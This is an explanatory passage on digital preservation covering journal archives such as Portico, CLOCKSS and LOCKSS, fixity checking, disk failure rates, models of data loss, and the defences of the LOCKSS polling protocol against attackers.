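Portico can act quickly when a publisher closes. The journal *Scholar Chatter* published peer-reviewed articles from June 2020 to March 2022, and the small society that produced it dissolved on 31 March. Less than five weeks later, on 4 May, Portico announced in its *Access alerts* that the journal was available again. Portico made it free to everyone because it had been open access.

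Most of what Portico has opened follows that pattern. Portico reported that it had opened 218 items by March 2025, 188 of them open access. The restriction on readers therefore affects a small part of the record so far, but it could affect much more if a large subscription publisher failed.

### When a library cancels its subscription

A library can also lose access by cancelling its subscription, even if the publisher is still operating. If it cancels a journal in 2026 after subscribing for ten years, it may have a contractual right to keep reading the issues from those ten years, known as post-cancellation or perpetual access. The right usually doesn't extend to older issues. The Philosophy Documentation Center's *If our library cancels an online subscription*, for example, limits it to issues published during the subscription.

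Portico can provide this access if the publisher has named it as a source and the library is a Portico participant. The library sends Portico a list of the volumes it bought, with invoices or other proof. Portico passes the claim to the publisher, which has 30 days to respond. Unless the publisher says it can't verify the claim, Portico opens those volumes to the library's network.

A publisher therefore can't block a claim by ignoring it. Under the 2016 version of the arrangement, the publisher also agreed that Portico's terms would override any conflicting terms in its agreement with the library. The CLOCKSS contract has no equivalent, because CLOCKSS releases material to everyone, and publishers would not accept such a release every time one library cancelled.

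### How much of the literature has a copy

Eve, who worked at the DOI registrar Crossref, tried to find out how many journal articles could be recovered from an archive. He took up to 1,000 random DOIs from each of Crossref's members, most of which are small publishers, 7,438,037 in all. He compared them with the holdings of eight archives: Portico, CLOCKSS, LOCKSS, the Internet Archive, HathiTrust, Scholars Portal, Brazil's Cariniana network and a free LOCKSS network run by the Public Knowledge Project, which makes journal software.

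At least one archive held 58.38% of the works, and Eve found no archived copy of 27.64%. He excluded the remaining 13.98% because they were too recent, were not journal articles or had inadequate dates. He therefore found no copy of about 32% of the works he could assess. 204 Crossref members, fewer than 1%, had at least three-quarters of their work in three or more archives. Elsevier was the only one of the seven largest publishers to meet that standard.

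A publisher with 1,000 articles counted as much in the sample as one with several million, so these figures don't mean that 28% of all articles are at risk. Large publishers tend to preserve more of their work, and a sample in proportion to output would probably have found a smaller gap. Eve must also have missed some copies, because the French national library did not respond to his request for data and he did not count university repositories or printed copies. On the other hand, he tested only articles with DOIs, which leaves out many small journals. He also matched most articles through records for whole journals or volumes, and a record that an archive holds a volume doesn't prove that it holds every article.

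The count for an individual publisher can be uncertain, as the case of Clarivate shows. Using archive data from February 2023, Eve found no preserved work in the sample of Clarivate's publications. In May 2023, Portico opened access to several Clarivate journals, including *Drugs of the Future*. Either the sample and the matching had missed these journals, or Portico had received them only shortly before opening them.

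Laakso and colleagues found 174 open-access journals that vanished from the Web between 2000 and 2019. They counted a journal as vanished if it had stopped publishing and less than half of its volumes were openly available. In 154 cases, nothing remained outside the traces in the Wayback Machine. To identify the journals, they compared old and new lists from several indexes, searched for titles that had dropped out, and used the Wayback Machine to confirm that the journals had once existed.

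Half of the vanished journals had ties to a university, research institute or scholarly society. More than a third disappeared within about a year of their last publication, which left little time to save them. The researchers also found almost 900 inactive journals that were still online but could easily disappear too.

The number 174 is a minimum. The researchers left out journals without their own serial number, and their lists went back only to 2010, so they probably missed many early losses. They also excluded any journal that a preservation service had registered, so the study can't measure how often archives succeed.

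Laakso and colleagues compare the vanished journals, equal to 1.2% of those in the main open-access directory, with the much smaller shares of archived journals that CLOCKSS and Portico had opened. They report those shares as 0.02% and 0.04%, but their counts, 64 of 26,000 journals and 138 of 33,803, give about 0.25% and 0.41%. The vanished share is therefore about three to five times as large as the archives' shares, rather than 30 to 60 times. The difference still supports their explanation that the archives mostly protect established publishers, whose journals are less likely to disappear.

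Cost and effort are part of the reason. An unpaid editor who runs a free journal on a university server may never have heard of Portico and may have no budget for a set-up fee. Libraries that pay for preservation also have less financial reason to protect journals they never bought. After Laakso and colleagues released a first version of their study, CLOCKSS, the Internet Archive, the Public Knowledge Project and two organisations that catalogue journals announced a joint effort to help small journals that charge neither readers nor authors.

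### Whether a closed archive would work when needed

The main practical objection to a dark archive is that nobody may discover a fault until the original is gone. It lacks the readers who report faults in an open archive, so an incomplete deposit could go unnoticed for twenty years.

CLOCKSS can answer part of this objection because its contract requires each library's machine to continuously audit its files and repair any damage. But this only protects what CLOCKSS collected. If the crawler missed a table of data in 2015, all twelve machines could hold the same incomplete article, and comparing their copies would not reveal the gap.

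Each library that participates in Portico can name up to four librarians who may open archived articles to test them, and publishers can inspect their own deposits. Portico's *Terms and Conditions of Use* forbid the librarians from passing the articles on to readers. These checks could catch the missing table, but only if somebody opens that article and knows what it should contain. The archive holds more than 155 million articles, books and other items, so most will never be checked this way.

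A test restoration would be more convincing. Staff could use only the archived files to rebuild a journal that is still online, then compare the result with the publisher's site. CLOCKSS can already do most of this, because when a publisher asks for a copy of its deposits, staff extract them with the same process they use for a real release. A cautious publisher could request a copy every few years, but it would have to pay a fee and would learn only about its own journals.

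Past releases are better evidence than either archive's assurances, since anyone can visit the open titles and check whether the articles work. Portico now counts 227 trigger events, and CLOCKSS had released 64 journals by 2020. But these were mostly single titles or small groups, and many of the publishers were still in business and could answer questions. The collapse of a publisher with two thousand journals would be much harder to handle. Its technical staff might already have left, creditors might dispute who owned the rights, and readers worldwide would want the articles at once.

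## How many copies to keep and how to check them

A repository protects the bits of its files by keeping several copies, checking them regularly and replacing any that have changed. It has to decide how many copies to pay for and how often to check them, but keeping any single event from damaging them all matters more than either number.

### Checking a file's fixity

Repositories usually test fixity with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short value. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different value. Newman and Rife (2017) contrast such functions with simpler checksums, which computers use to catch errors when moving data. A simple checksum catches most accidental changes, but an attacker can easily construct a different file with the same checksum, which nobody can do in practice with a sound cryptographic hash.

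For the table of river heights, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The river authority computes the file's hash before sending it, and the repository computes it again on arrival. If the values differ, the repository asks for the file again.
2. The repository records the hash in a manifest, which is a list of files and their hashes. It keeps a copy of the manifest apart from the files.
3. At fixed intervals, software reads every copy of the file in full and recomputes the hash.
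4. The software compares each result with the manifest. It also reports missing files and files that the manifest does not list.
5. If one copy fails, staff replace it from a copy that still matches, then check the replacement.
6. The repository logs the date, the result and any repair.

The check on arrival is easy to neglect. The Library of Congress (2014) describes how to do it with Bagger, a program that packages files with a manifest of their checksums. But many depositors send no checksums. The National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), a consortium of institutions that preserve digital material, surveys fixity practice every four years. NDSA (2021) reported that repositories still had difficulty getting checksums from depositors, and that interrupted network transfers were the most common cause of failed checks. If a transfer stops halfway and the repository computes its first checksum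 from the partial file, later checks will pass even though the file is incomplete.

A matching hash shows that the bits are the same as when the repository recorded the hash, provided that nobody has altered the manifest and the hash function is still secure. It does not show that the gauge was accurate, that the file came from the river authority, or that anyone can still open it.

A mismatch can also be ambiguous, because the error may be in the manifest. Staff can usually locate the error by comparing the copies. If two copies match the manifest and a third does not, the third is damaged. If all the copies agree with one another but not with the manifest, either the manifest is wrong or someone has changed every copy.

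In the latest survey, NDSA (2026) found that 94% of 89 respondents used fixity information. They varied widely in how often they checked it, where they recorded it and which algorithms they used.

### Tampering and ageing hash functions

A manifest offers little protection against someone who can edit it. An intruder who changes a reading from 2.41 to 6.41 can also update the file's hash in the manifest, and every later check of that copy will pass. Repair software that relies on the manifest might then replace the good copies with the altered one. The LOCKSS program therefore regards a central store of checksums as a single point of attack on all the copies, however widely a repository spreads them. Keeping copies of the manifest under different administrators makes the attack harder, because the intruder would have to change them all.

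A repository can also digitally sign the manifest. Staff create the signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An intruder who edits the manifest cannot produce a valid signature for the new version without the secret key. This protection fails if the repository stores the secret key on a server the intruder controls.

The log of checks and repairs needs protection as well. In a chained log, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so anyone who alters an entry breaks its link to the next one. An intruder who controls the whole log could hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes. To make this detectable, the repository can regularly publish the newest hash or send it to another institution as evidence of what the log contained on that date. Signatures and chained logs only reveal tampering, so the repository still needs an intact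 copy of the file to repair the damage.

Hash functions become weaker as researchers find new attacks. In 2004 researchers produced different files with the same MD5 hash, and in 2017 others did the same for SHA-1, a newer function. Mitcham, writing for the Digital Preservation Coalition, reported that MD5 was still the most common choice in NDSA's 2021 survey, although many organisations used more than one function. MD5 still detects accidental damage well. But a dishonest depositor could prepare two files with the same hash, deposit the harmless one and later substitute the other. Forging a match for a file that someone else made is much harder.

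A repository has to replace a hash function while it can still trust the old one. It checks each file against the old hash, computes a new hash from the same bits, and records both in a dated, signed entry. If it waits until attackers can forge matches, a substituted file could pass the old check, and the repository would then compute the new hash from the forgery.

### How storage fails

The best figures on disk failure come from Backblaze, a cloud storage company that publishes statistics on its own drives. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 hard drives between April and June, an annual rate of 1.73%. The rate for 2025 was 1.36% (Backblaze, 2026).

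The rates for individual models in Doyle's table range from 0% to 9.33%. Some models had few drives, and those with no failures had at most 1,079 each. Age explains only part of the difference. One 24-terabyte model whose drives averaged about a year old failed at 3.3% a year, while an 8-terabyte model averaging more than nine years old failed at 2.46%. A repository that buys only one model of disk therefore runs a considerable risk of choosing one with a high failure rate.

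*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2006) pays particular attention to latent faults, such as damaged sectors, accidental deletions and missing encryption keys. Unlike a dead disk, these faults go unnoticed until someone reads the data.

*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008) measured silent corruption, a latent fault in which a disk returns wrong data without reporting an error. The study covered 1.53 million disks over 41 months in systems made by Network Appliance, now called NetApp. The systems stored a checksum with every four-kilobyte block and read their disks from end to end about every two weeks to look for errors, a process called scrubbing.

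The researchers found about 400,000 mismatches on 3,855 disks. Silent corruption affected 0.86% of the "nearline" disks, which use the same kind of connection as desktop drives, and 0.065% of the enterprise disks. In a year, about 9.5% of nearline disks developed unreadable sectors, which the disk itself could detect, and about 0.5% developed silent corruption.

Scrubbing found 49% of the mismatches on nearline disks and 73% of those on enterprise disks. About 8% of the nearline mismatches were found only while a system was rebuilding a failed disk from the remaining disks. By then the system had lost some of its redundancy and needed the remaining disks to be intact.

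The errors also clustered. A nearline disk had a 0.66% chance of developing a mismatch in its first 17 months, but a disk with one bad block had a 60% chance of having more. In one system, 92 disks developed corruption. The researchers estimated the chance of this happening at less than one in a trillion if the disks had become corrupted independently, and suspected a shared part such as an adapter.

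The hardware is now about twenty years old, and the data came only from customers who let their systems send logs to the manufacturer, so the exact rates may not apply to current disks. The causes have probably changed less. Disks run complicated internal software, which can write data in the wrong place or report that it has saved data when it has not. If the data was not saved, the old block may remain on the disk with its old checksum, and the two still match. A hash of the whole file, kept in a separate manifest, would expose the error.

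### A simple model of loss

Suppose each copy of a file has a probability λ of being damaged in a year, and damage to one copy does not make damage to another more likely. Staff check all n copies every T years and immediately repair any damage.

Between two checks, a particular copy suffers damage with a probability of about λT, so all n copies suffer it with a probability of about (λT)^n. There are 1/T intervals in a year. If λT is small, the yearly chance of losing every copy is therefore about:

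(λT)^n ÷ T = λ^n × T^(n−1)

If λ = 0.02, slightly above the current failure rate for disks, the chance of losing all three copies with yearly checks is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million a year. Quarterly checks divide this by 16, to 5 in ten million.

Without checks, each copy would have an 87% chance of damage over a century, and there would be a 65% chance that all three were damaged. Even ten unchecked copies would leave a 24% chance of loss. Checking three copies every year would reduce the chance of loss to 0.08%.

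Now add a common-cause failure that destroys every copy, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year.

| Copies and checks | Yearly loss from independent damage | Loss over a century, independent damage only | Loss over a century with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, yearly | 4 in 10,000 | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| Three, yearly | 8 in a million | 0.08% | 9.6% |
| Three, quarterly | 5 in ten million | 0.005% | 9.5% |
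| Four, yearly | 1.6 in ten million | 0.002% | 9.5% |

The common cause alone gives about a 9.5% chance of loss over a century. Once a repository has three copies and checks them every year, a fourth copy exposed to the same common cause makes almost no difference. Halving the yearly chance of the common cause from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would reduce the chance of loss over a century to about 5%.

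The model is crude, and the calculation covers only one set of three disks. If a large collection occupied 1,000 such sets, the chance of losing at least one to independent damage would be about 0.8% a year. More copies or faster repairs would then be more useful, although each loss would affect only a thousandth of the collection, while the common cause would destroy all of it.

Nobody has measured the rate of common-cause failures, so 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. It may be much too low for copies that all depend on one company. *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies* (Altman and Landau, 2019) cites reviews suggesting that half of all firms disappear within a decade, or nearly 7% a year. A company can disappear without destroying its customers' files, but the customers may have little time to move them.

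### Damage that copies share

Baker and colleagues included shared causes in a formula of much the same form. For two copies in which latent faults are the main threat, they estimated the average time until loss as:

α × M² ÷ (D + R)

Here M is the average time before a copy develops a latent fault, D is the average time before a check finds the fault, and R is the time to repair it. The factor α is 1 if the copies fail independently, and falls towards 0 as they become more likely to fail together.

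In one paper's example, a disk develops a latent fault every 32 years on average. Checking it three times a year finds the fault after two months on average, and the repair time is negligible. If the copies fail independently, the average time until loss is about 6,100 years, and the chance of loss within 50 years is 0.8%. That chance rises to 79% without checks, and to 7.8% with checks but correlated faults (a correlation factor of 0.1).

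The 79% is probably too high, because the calculation counts a bad sector on each disk as a loss even if the two sectors belong to different files. Baker and colleagues also admitted that they lacked field data for parts of the model. Their α ranges from 1 down to about 2 in a million, so the correlated figure is only an example.

A similar calculation gives the value of another copy. For a disk that fails once in 1.4 million hours and takes 20 minutes to restore, an extra copy multiplies the average time until loss by about four million if the copies fail independently, but by only ten at the strongest correlation between failures that was considered.

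More reliable hardware is an expensive alternative to more copies. In 2005 an enterprise disk cost 14 times as much per gigabyte as a consumer disk, and its chance of failing within five years was 3% rather than 7%. Baker and colleagues concluded that a repository would do better to spend the money on additional copies on cheap disks, provided the copies were sufficiently independent.

The most familiar way to make copies independent is to keep them far apart, because a single event can disable both the original and a nearby backup. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a New York data centre, a backup centre across the river took over its work. But staff could not reach the backup centre through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually stopped because it could not keep running unattended.

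Copies in different places can still share weaknesses in their equipment. Disks from one manufacturing batch have the same internal software and age at a similar rate, and servers with the same operating system can be infected by the same worm. A repository that replaces its equipment in stages gets some variety without much extra effort. Using different software for each copy gives more protection, but staff have to learn and maintain several systems.

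Shared administrators are a greater danger, because someone who can delete every copy can do so by mistake. The British Library designed its archive so that no administrator could affect more than one copy. Baker and colleagues thought this was probably better than requiring two people to approve every dangerous command. In a crisis, both people may share a false assumption and approve the same mistake.

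Copies may also depend on the same funder or legal system. Three universities in different countries might all pay for their storage from the same foundation's grant. The record labels' suit against the Internet Archive put all of its own copies at risk at once.

Some connections between copies are harder to find. Two cloud services may both rent their storage from a third company. A repository may also encrypt every copy with the same key, so that losing the key means losing all of them. Altman and Landau recommend keeping at least four copies of the keys, checking them monthly, and having different people administer the keys and the encrypted files. To find hidden dependencies, Baker and colleagues suggest running a system without outside services, such as the one that translates web names into network addresses, and seeing what breaks.

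Using independent institutions means that the repository loses bulk discounts, has to coordinate more organisations, and gives more people an opportunity to leak confidential files. But if three copies already share an administrator, a budget and a legal jurisdiction, moving one of them to an independent institution will usually protect the collection better than adding a fourth copy under the same arrangements.

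### What happens when storage services fail

Altman and Landau simulated a more realistic version of the problem hundreds of thousands of times on a computer. In each simulation, a library stores copies of a 10,000-document collection with several separate services. Random events damage individual documents, close a service or destroy several services at once. The library learns of the damage only when it checks.

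Three copies with yearly checks survived better than five that nobody checked. Five copies with yearly checks lasted a century with little or no loss across the plausible range of disk quality, but this assumed that the services holding them stayed open. When Altman and Landau simulated services closing at random, five copies with yearly checks were safe over the long term only if at least half of the services would last eight to ten years.

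Spreading the yearly check over four quarters greatly improved the results, although the library read no more data. Because the library contacted every service four times a year, it found out sooner when one had closed and could send a new copy elsewhere.

Simultaneous failures were much more damaging. When frequent shocks destroyed two services at a time, neither five nor seven copies with quarterly checks gave enough protection, but weekly checks worked much better. When shocks destroyed three services at a time, even nine copies with monthly checks were not safe, though eight copies with weekly checks might be safe.

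Altman and Landau recommend keeping five to seven diverse copies and checking the whole collection once a year, a different part each week. By comparison, Portico keeps three copies and CLOCKSS keeps twelve.

The recommended number depends heavily on the study's assumptions. The study assumes a frequency for the shocks instead of measuring it, and makes some of them deliberately severe. It also assumes that services disappear without warning. A repository whose partners would give notice before closing has more time to make another copy, so it may need fewer. Three copies at institutions with separate staff, funding and legal systems could be safer than seven at cloud companies that use the same supplier.

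### The NDSA Levels

Many repositories can start with NDSA's *Levels of Digital Preservation* (2026), a one-page grid of practical guidance first published in 2013. An organisation can be at different levels for different kinds of work. The table summarises three of the grid's five rows, using NDSA's 2019 wording.

| Level | Copies | Integrity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two complete copies in separate locations | Verify the depositor's checksums or create new ones; scan for viruses | Decide who may read, change, move or delete files |
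| 2 | Three copies, at least one in a different geographic location | Verify files after moving or copying them; keep a separate copy of the checksums | Document those permissions and apply them |
| 3 | At least one copy where the disaster threat is different, and one on another type of storage | Verify files at fixed intervals; document the results | Log who did what to the files |
| 4 | At least three copies, each in a place with a different disaster threat; as much variety in storage as possible | Also verify files after particular events; repair or replace damaged files | Review the logs periodically |

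The March 2026 revision made only minor changes to the wording on storage and descriptive records. According to NDSA (2026), the main addition is a guide to environmental sustainability, and the supporting documents now emphasise that not every organisation needs to reach Level 4.

The grid is easy to use and puts the basic tasks in a sensible order, but it includes regular checking at Level 3 and repair of damaged files only at Level 4. In the loss model, checking protects the collection only because staff repair the damage they find, so a repository should do both from the start.

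The grid also describes independence mainly by location and type of storage. Its instruction to avoid single points of failure could cover administrators, funders and legal systems, but does not name them. Three copies on three continents could meet the location requirement for Level 4 even if one employee could delete them all. The grid also does not specify how long the "fixed intervals" between checks should be.

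### How often to check

Advice on how often to check files varies. Orbis Cascade Alliance's *File Fixity & Data Integrity* suggests monthly, quarterly or yearly checks, and notes that more frequent checks are more likely to catch errors in time. The University of Melbourne's *Fixity checking* says the choice depends on the type of storage, how well staff maintain it and the size of the collection. It also asks repositories to consider the cost and environmental impact, because computing checksums uses a lot of processing power.

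When a repository checks copies on its own disks, it pays mainly for electricity, equipment and staff time. Reading a full 20-terabyte disk takes about a day. In the cloud, the provider may also charge for downloads. At $50 a terabyte, downloading 100 terabytes every quarter would cost $20,000 a year, compared with about $25,000 a year to store them at Amazon's standard price of roughly $250 a terabyte. The repository could avoid the download by running the check inside the provider's system, but it would then have to trust the result that system reports.

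Altman and Landau propose a check that uses fewer resources and requires less trust in the storage service. The repository sends the service a new random number, and the service returns a hash of that number combined with the file. Because the number changes each time, the service cannot reuse an old answer. To verify the answer, the repository needs another copy of the file or a set of answers it prepared before sending the file away.

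The evidence that reading wears out disks is weak. Baker and colleagues warn that extra reading might cause more faults, but they cite earlier work suggesting that reading on a sensible schedule still improves reliability considerably. Bairavasundaram and colleagues found no clear relationship between how heavily customers used their systems and how much silent corruption developed. They had figures only for whole systems, each with 14 to several hundred disks, so they could have missed an effect on individual disks.

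To check a tape, a person or machine has to fetch it, mount it and return it, and could lose or damage it at any step. Reading a tape also degrades it. Baker and colleagues therefore preferred disks for copies that need frequent checks. A tape on a shelf is harder for an online intruder to reach, but an insider could still destroy it, and the repository might not find out for years.

A repository can save effort by checking part of its collection at a time, as long as it eventually covers everything. If it checks a 2% it hasn't yet checked each week, it finishes in 50 weeks. If it instead draws a new random 2% of the whole collection each week, it will check some files repeatedly and miss about 35% of the collection over a year. Altman and Landau consider this kind of sampling ineffective, because damage can keep accumulating in the files it misses.

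Checking whether a copy still exists takes much less work than checking every bit. In Altman and Landau's simulations, reading a few documents was enough to show whether a service was still running. A repository could do this every week and spread a full check over the year. The weekly test would catch a closed account or an unpaid bill quickly, while the full check would find gradual damage to individual files. Frequent tests can also limit some common-cause failures. For example, an intruder who deletes one copy a month does much less harm if staff notice the first deletion within a week.

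Scheduled checks should also start automatically. In NDSA's 2021 survey, most respondents still started their checking software by hand, so a staff vacancy or a busy month could delay the work. An auditor will want to see a working method for detecting corruption. CLOCKSS relies on continuous comparisons by its LOCKSS machines, as described in *5.1.1.3 Effective mechanisms to detect bit corruption or loss*.

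Automatic repair is more controversial. Baker and colleagues favour it because another copy might fail while a damaged one awaits repair, but they acknowledge that faulty or compromised repair software can damage good files. The LOCKSS team is more cautious, arguing that a system built to repair copies quickly can also spread bad ones quickly. Its software repairs a file automatically only when an overwhelming majority of the copies agree. Otherwise, it leaves time for people to investigate.

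If one file on one disk fails its check and all the other copies match the signed manifest, software can safely replace it. If thousands of files fail on the same day, or a file's copies differ and its correct contents are unclear, the repository should stop automatic repairs and have someone find the cause before changing anything.

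## LOCKSS, in which libraries check and repair each other's copies

With LOCKSS, each library keeps its own copy of a journal, and the libraries' machines find and repair damage by comparing their copies. No library has authority over the others, and none holds a master copy. The design suits institutions that want to cooperate but do not fully trust one another.

Reich and Rosenthal began the project at Stanford in 1998 and modeled it on paper libraries. In a lecture that Rosenthal published in 2025, they recalled that the US government used to send its printed documents to more than 1,000 libraries. To withdraw a document, officials had to ask the librarians, so everyone could see what was happening. If the document was online, officials could just delete the file. Reich and Rosenthal wanted digital copies to be like the printed ones, "easy to find some of" but hard to find all of.

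### Why there is no master copy and no permanent key

A signed manifest protects a collection only while its owner keeps the signing key secret. In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) thought owners could not be expected to do this for decades. A library can protect a journal by making more copies and letting others compare them, but each extra copy of a secret key is another chance for a leak. If the key leaks, recovery is extremely difficult, and if the owner loses it, nobody can regenerate it. Encrypting the journals would mean the library had to preserve the encryption key too. LOCKSS machines therefore create new keys for each poll and discard them afterwards.

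Libraries also had no master copy to consult. Publishers did not sign their articles or list the files that made up an issue, and crawlers sometimes missed files. A library's best evidence that it had the right article was that many other libraries had independently collected the same one.

Separate copies also made it easier to get publishers' permission. Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, "We trade extra replicas for fewer lawyers." A subscribing library's readers could already see the journal, so most publishers saw little risk in letting the library keep a copy for them. A central archive needed permission to republish, which was much harder to negotiate.

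### One poll, step by step

The machines compare their holdings one archival unit at a time, usually a year's run of a journal. CLOCKSS sets out the procedure in an undated document that appears to come from about 2014:

1. One machine, the poller, picks an archival unit at random. It invites a random sample of the other machines to vote and sends each a new random number.
2. Each voter chooses a random number of its own. For every file in its copy of the unit, it computes a hash of the two numbers followed by the file's content, and sends the results to the poller.
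3. The poller computes the same hashes from its own files, using each voter's pair of numbers, and tallies the matches.
4. The poller looks for files that disagree with the consensus and for files that it lacks but the consensus includes. It also looks for files that no longer match the checksums it recorded when it stored them.
5. It fetches a replacement for each bad or missing file from a voter that agreed with the consensus, and checks the replacement against the votes.

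As in Altman and Landau's proposed check, the new random numbers stop a voter from reusing old answers. Without them, a voter whose disk had failed could go on for years sending hashes it had saved on the first day. The voter's own number likewise forces the poller to reread its files.

A correct vote proves only that the voter could read the content when it answered. Two dishonest hosts could share one disk and both vote correctly, so a network needs some other assurance that its members keep separate copies.

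LOCKSS repairs a file automatically only after an overwhelming vote, which in the 2003 design means at least ten valid votes with no more than three on the losing side. If exactly ten machines vote, the poller keeps its copy when seven or more agree with it and seeks a repair when three or fewer do. If four, five or six agree, it raises an alarm and people decide what to do. Random faults damage each copy differently, so a damaged copy normally loses by a wide margin. A close vote suggests that several machines hold the same altered text, which is a sign of an attack.

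### Five machines and one damaged file

Suppose libraries A to E all hold the table of river heights, and a flipped bit at library A has changed 2.41 to 6.41. Library A calls a poll. Real machines use a secure hash function, but simple arithmetic shows the principle. Here, each machine multiplies the two random numbers by the reading without its decimal point (241 or 641), divides the product by 97 and reports the remainder.

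| Voter | A's number | Voter's number | Voter's answer | A's result before repair | A's result after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 35 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| C | 58 | 7 | 70 | 92 | 70 |
| D | 81 | 22 | 43 | 87 | 43 |
| E | 29 | 64 | 29 | 88 | 29 |

All four voters disagree with A, so A fetches the file from one of them, recalculates and matches every vote. If A sends B the number 50 in the next poll and B chooses 9, the correct answer is 4, so B would fail if it repeated its old answer of 49. With only four possible voters, this network would need a quorum smaller than ten.

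CLOCKSS staff ran much the same test when auditors asked to see a repair. They used five copies of the LOCKSS program and some made-up files, because polls on real journals take a long time and many run at once. In the first poll, the machines agreed completely. The staff then damaged one file at the poller. All four voters disagreed with the poller's version, and the poller obtained a good copy.

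The test confirmed that the procedure works, but it used a tiny collection. Monitoring the real network for 59 days provided better evidence. The overwhelming majority of the more than 40,000 polls completed in that time ended in complete agreement. CLOCKSS thought the others probably involved machines that were still collecting the content.

### Repairing a journal without giving it away

A repair sends part of a journal from one library to another, which could let a library obtain a subscription journal without paying. A voter therefore supplies closed content only if it has a record of an earlier poll in which the damaged machine agreed with it about the same archival unit. A machine that had never held the journal could not have produced the matching hashes. In another CLOCKSS test, the five machines first established agreement. The staff then damaged ten files on one machine, and the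 other machines repaired the files.

The rule also encourages libraries to take part, since a machine that never votes cannot get repairs. But it prevents a new library from getting its first copy through the protocol. If the publisher has closed, the network's administrators must find another way to fill the new machine. When an old machine is replaced, LOCKSS's *Introduction to the Migration* (2026) strongly recommends giving the new one the same network address, because the other machines identify it partly by that address.

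### How often CLOCKSS compares its copies

In about 2014, each of the 12 CLOCKSS machines called a poll on each of its archival units roughly every 100 days, so on average some machine checked its copy of a given unit about every eight days.

Damage could still last much longer than eight days, because a poll repaired only the poller's copy. A machine with a damaged copy had to wait for its own next poll, about 50 days away on average. At the time, the LOCKSS team was studying a change that would let each poll check the voters' copies as well.

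CLOCKSS says its collection has grown to 64 million journal articles and 571,545 books, so the old interval may no longer apply. It does not appear to have published a newer one. Its *Archive Nodes* still lists 12 machines at 11 institutions, with two at Stanford.

### An attacker who rewrites an article

Maniatis and colleagues simulated an attacker who wants to replace a journal's text everywhere without raising an alarm. The simulated network has 1,000 machines, and each calls a poll every three months. At the start, the attacker takes over some of them all at once, perhaps through a software flaw. He has unlimited computing power and network addresses, and he knows the protocol's settings. His machines behave honestly for up to 20 years while recommending one another to honest machines. After that, they vote for the false text, but only in polls they are certain to win.

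Three defences work against him:

- Rate limits: honest machines call polls on their own schedule. The attacker can corrupt an honest copy only during one of that machine's own polls, so more computing power does not speed up his attack.
- Costly participation: a machine must prove that it has done a large, otherwise useless calculation before others will deal with it. In the simulation, a poller spends about 17 minutes of computing time on each voter, and the voter spends about 13. This makes fake identities expensive to maintain.
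- Random sampling: each poller invites 20 machines at random from a list that it keeps changing. It adds some machines that voters recommend and some that its operator chose from institutions the library knows.

Sampling makes it unlikely that hostile machines will dominate a vote. If a third of the machines on a poller's list are hostile and all 20 invited machines vote, the binomial formula gives a chance of about 3 in a million that at least 17 are hostile. If half the list is hostile, the chance is about 1 in 780. The attacker therefore spends years trying to fill honest machines' lists with his own machines.

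The simulation counted damage as permanent once more than half of all copies were bad. The results below are for networks that refreshed 10% of each list from the operator's own choices.

| Machines taken over at the start | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 8% | The attacker could not fill 40% of honest machines' lists within 20 years |
| 8% | After more than 16 years of waiting and one of attacking, he had corrupted another 0.8% of copies |
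| 34% | No permanent damage; a reader's chance of meeting a bad copy rose by 2.7 percentage points |
| 35% to 40% | Permanent damage in at most 12% of runs |

Across all the settings tested, the attack raised the share of readers who could see a false article by at most 3.5 percentage points without causing permanent damage. That increase came on top of the copies the attacker seized at the start, so with 34% of the machines seized, more than a third of readers could still see a false article. The protocol contained the break-in, but people would have had to find and clean the captured machines.

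The settings also affect how much of the network an attacker must take over before permanent damage becomes possible. When the share of operator-chosen machines fell from 10% to 4%, that threshold was about 23%.

False alarms were rare enough that staff could take every alarm seriously. Even if every machine suffered undetected damage once every five years, an average machine would raise a false alarm about once every 120 years. In more than 200 machine-years of real testing, the team had seen such damage affect polls on only one machine.

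The designers ran these simulations themselves and had not shown that their simulated attacker used the best possible strategy. They also assumed that he took over machines only at the start. A real attacker could keep finding new flaws, though administrators could also repair the machines he had captured.

### An attacker who prevents the checks

An attacker can also do harm without altering anything, by stopping the polls long enough for ordinary disk faults to accumulate. The 2003 protocol was vulnerable to this attack, since about 50 hostile machines could keep a network of 1,000 from checking and repairing its content.

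Giuli and colleagues changed the protocol so that a poller collects votes one at a time over about three months, instead of needing all its voters at once. Each machine records which others owe it votes, and for each archival unit it considers at most one invitation a day from these machines and unknown ones combined. It also keeps to its own polling schedule during an attack, so the attacker cannot make it poll too often or too rarely.

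Pollers also occasionally request repairs they don't need. This hides which machines are damaged and keeps the repair process in regular use. Giuli and colleagues warned that a mechanism people use only in emergencies is unlikely to work when they need it.

They simulated 100 libraries for two years. Each library held up to 600 archival units of half a gigabyte, and undetected damage struck one block per disk every five years. For the largest collections, the average share of damaged copies was as follows.

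| Attack | Copies damaged at an average moment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.052% |
| A two-year flood of worthless invitations to every library | 0.059% |
| Hostile machines call as many polls as they can and complete each one | 0.062% |
| Every library loses its connection for 180 days at a time, with 30 days between attacks | 0.35% |

An attacker who called real polls had to put in about as much computing effort as the libraries did. These polls raised the average load on a library's machine from 9% to 21%, so libraries had to buy more capacity than they normally used. Cutting the network connections did more damage, but an attack had to last longer than 30 days to make successful polls ten times rarer.

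The slow schedule also delays recovery. A library that loses a whole disk may need several three-month rounds to restore it, unless staff step in. The simulated collections came to only 300 gigabytes, about a tenth of what a large library would add in a year. The simulated attacker was outside the network, and Giuli and colleagues had not yet tested this attack together with the infiltrator from the 2003 study.

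### One program on every machine

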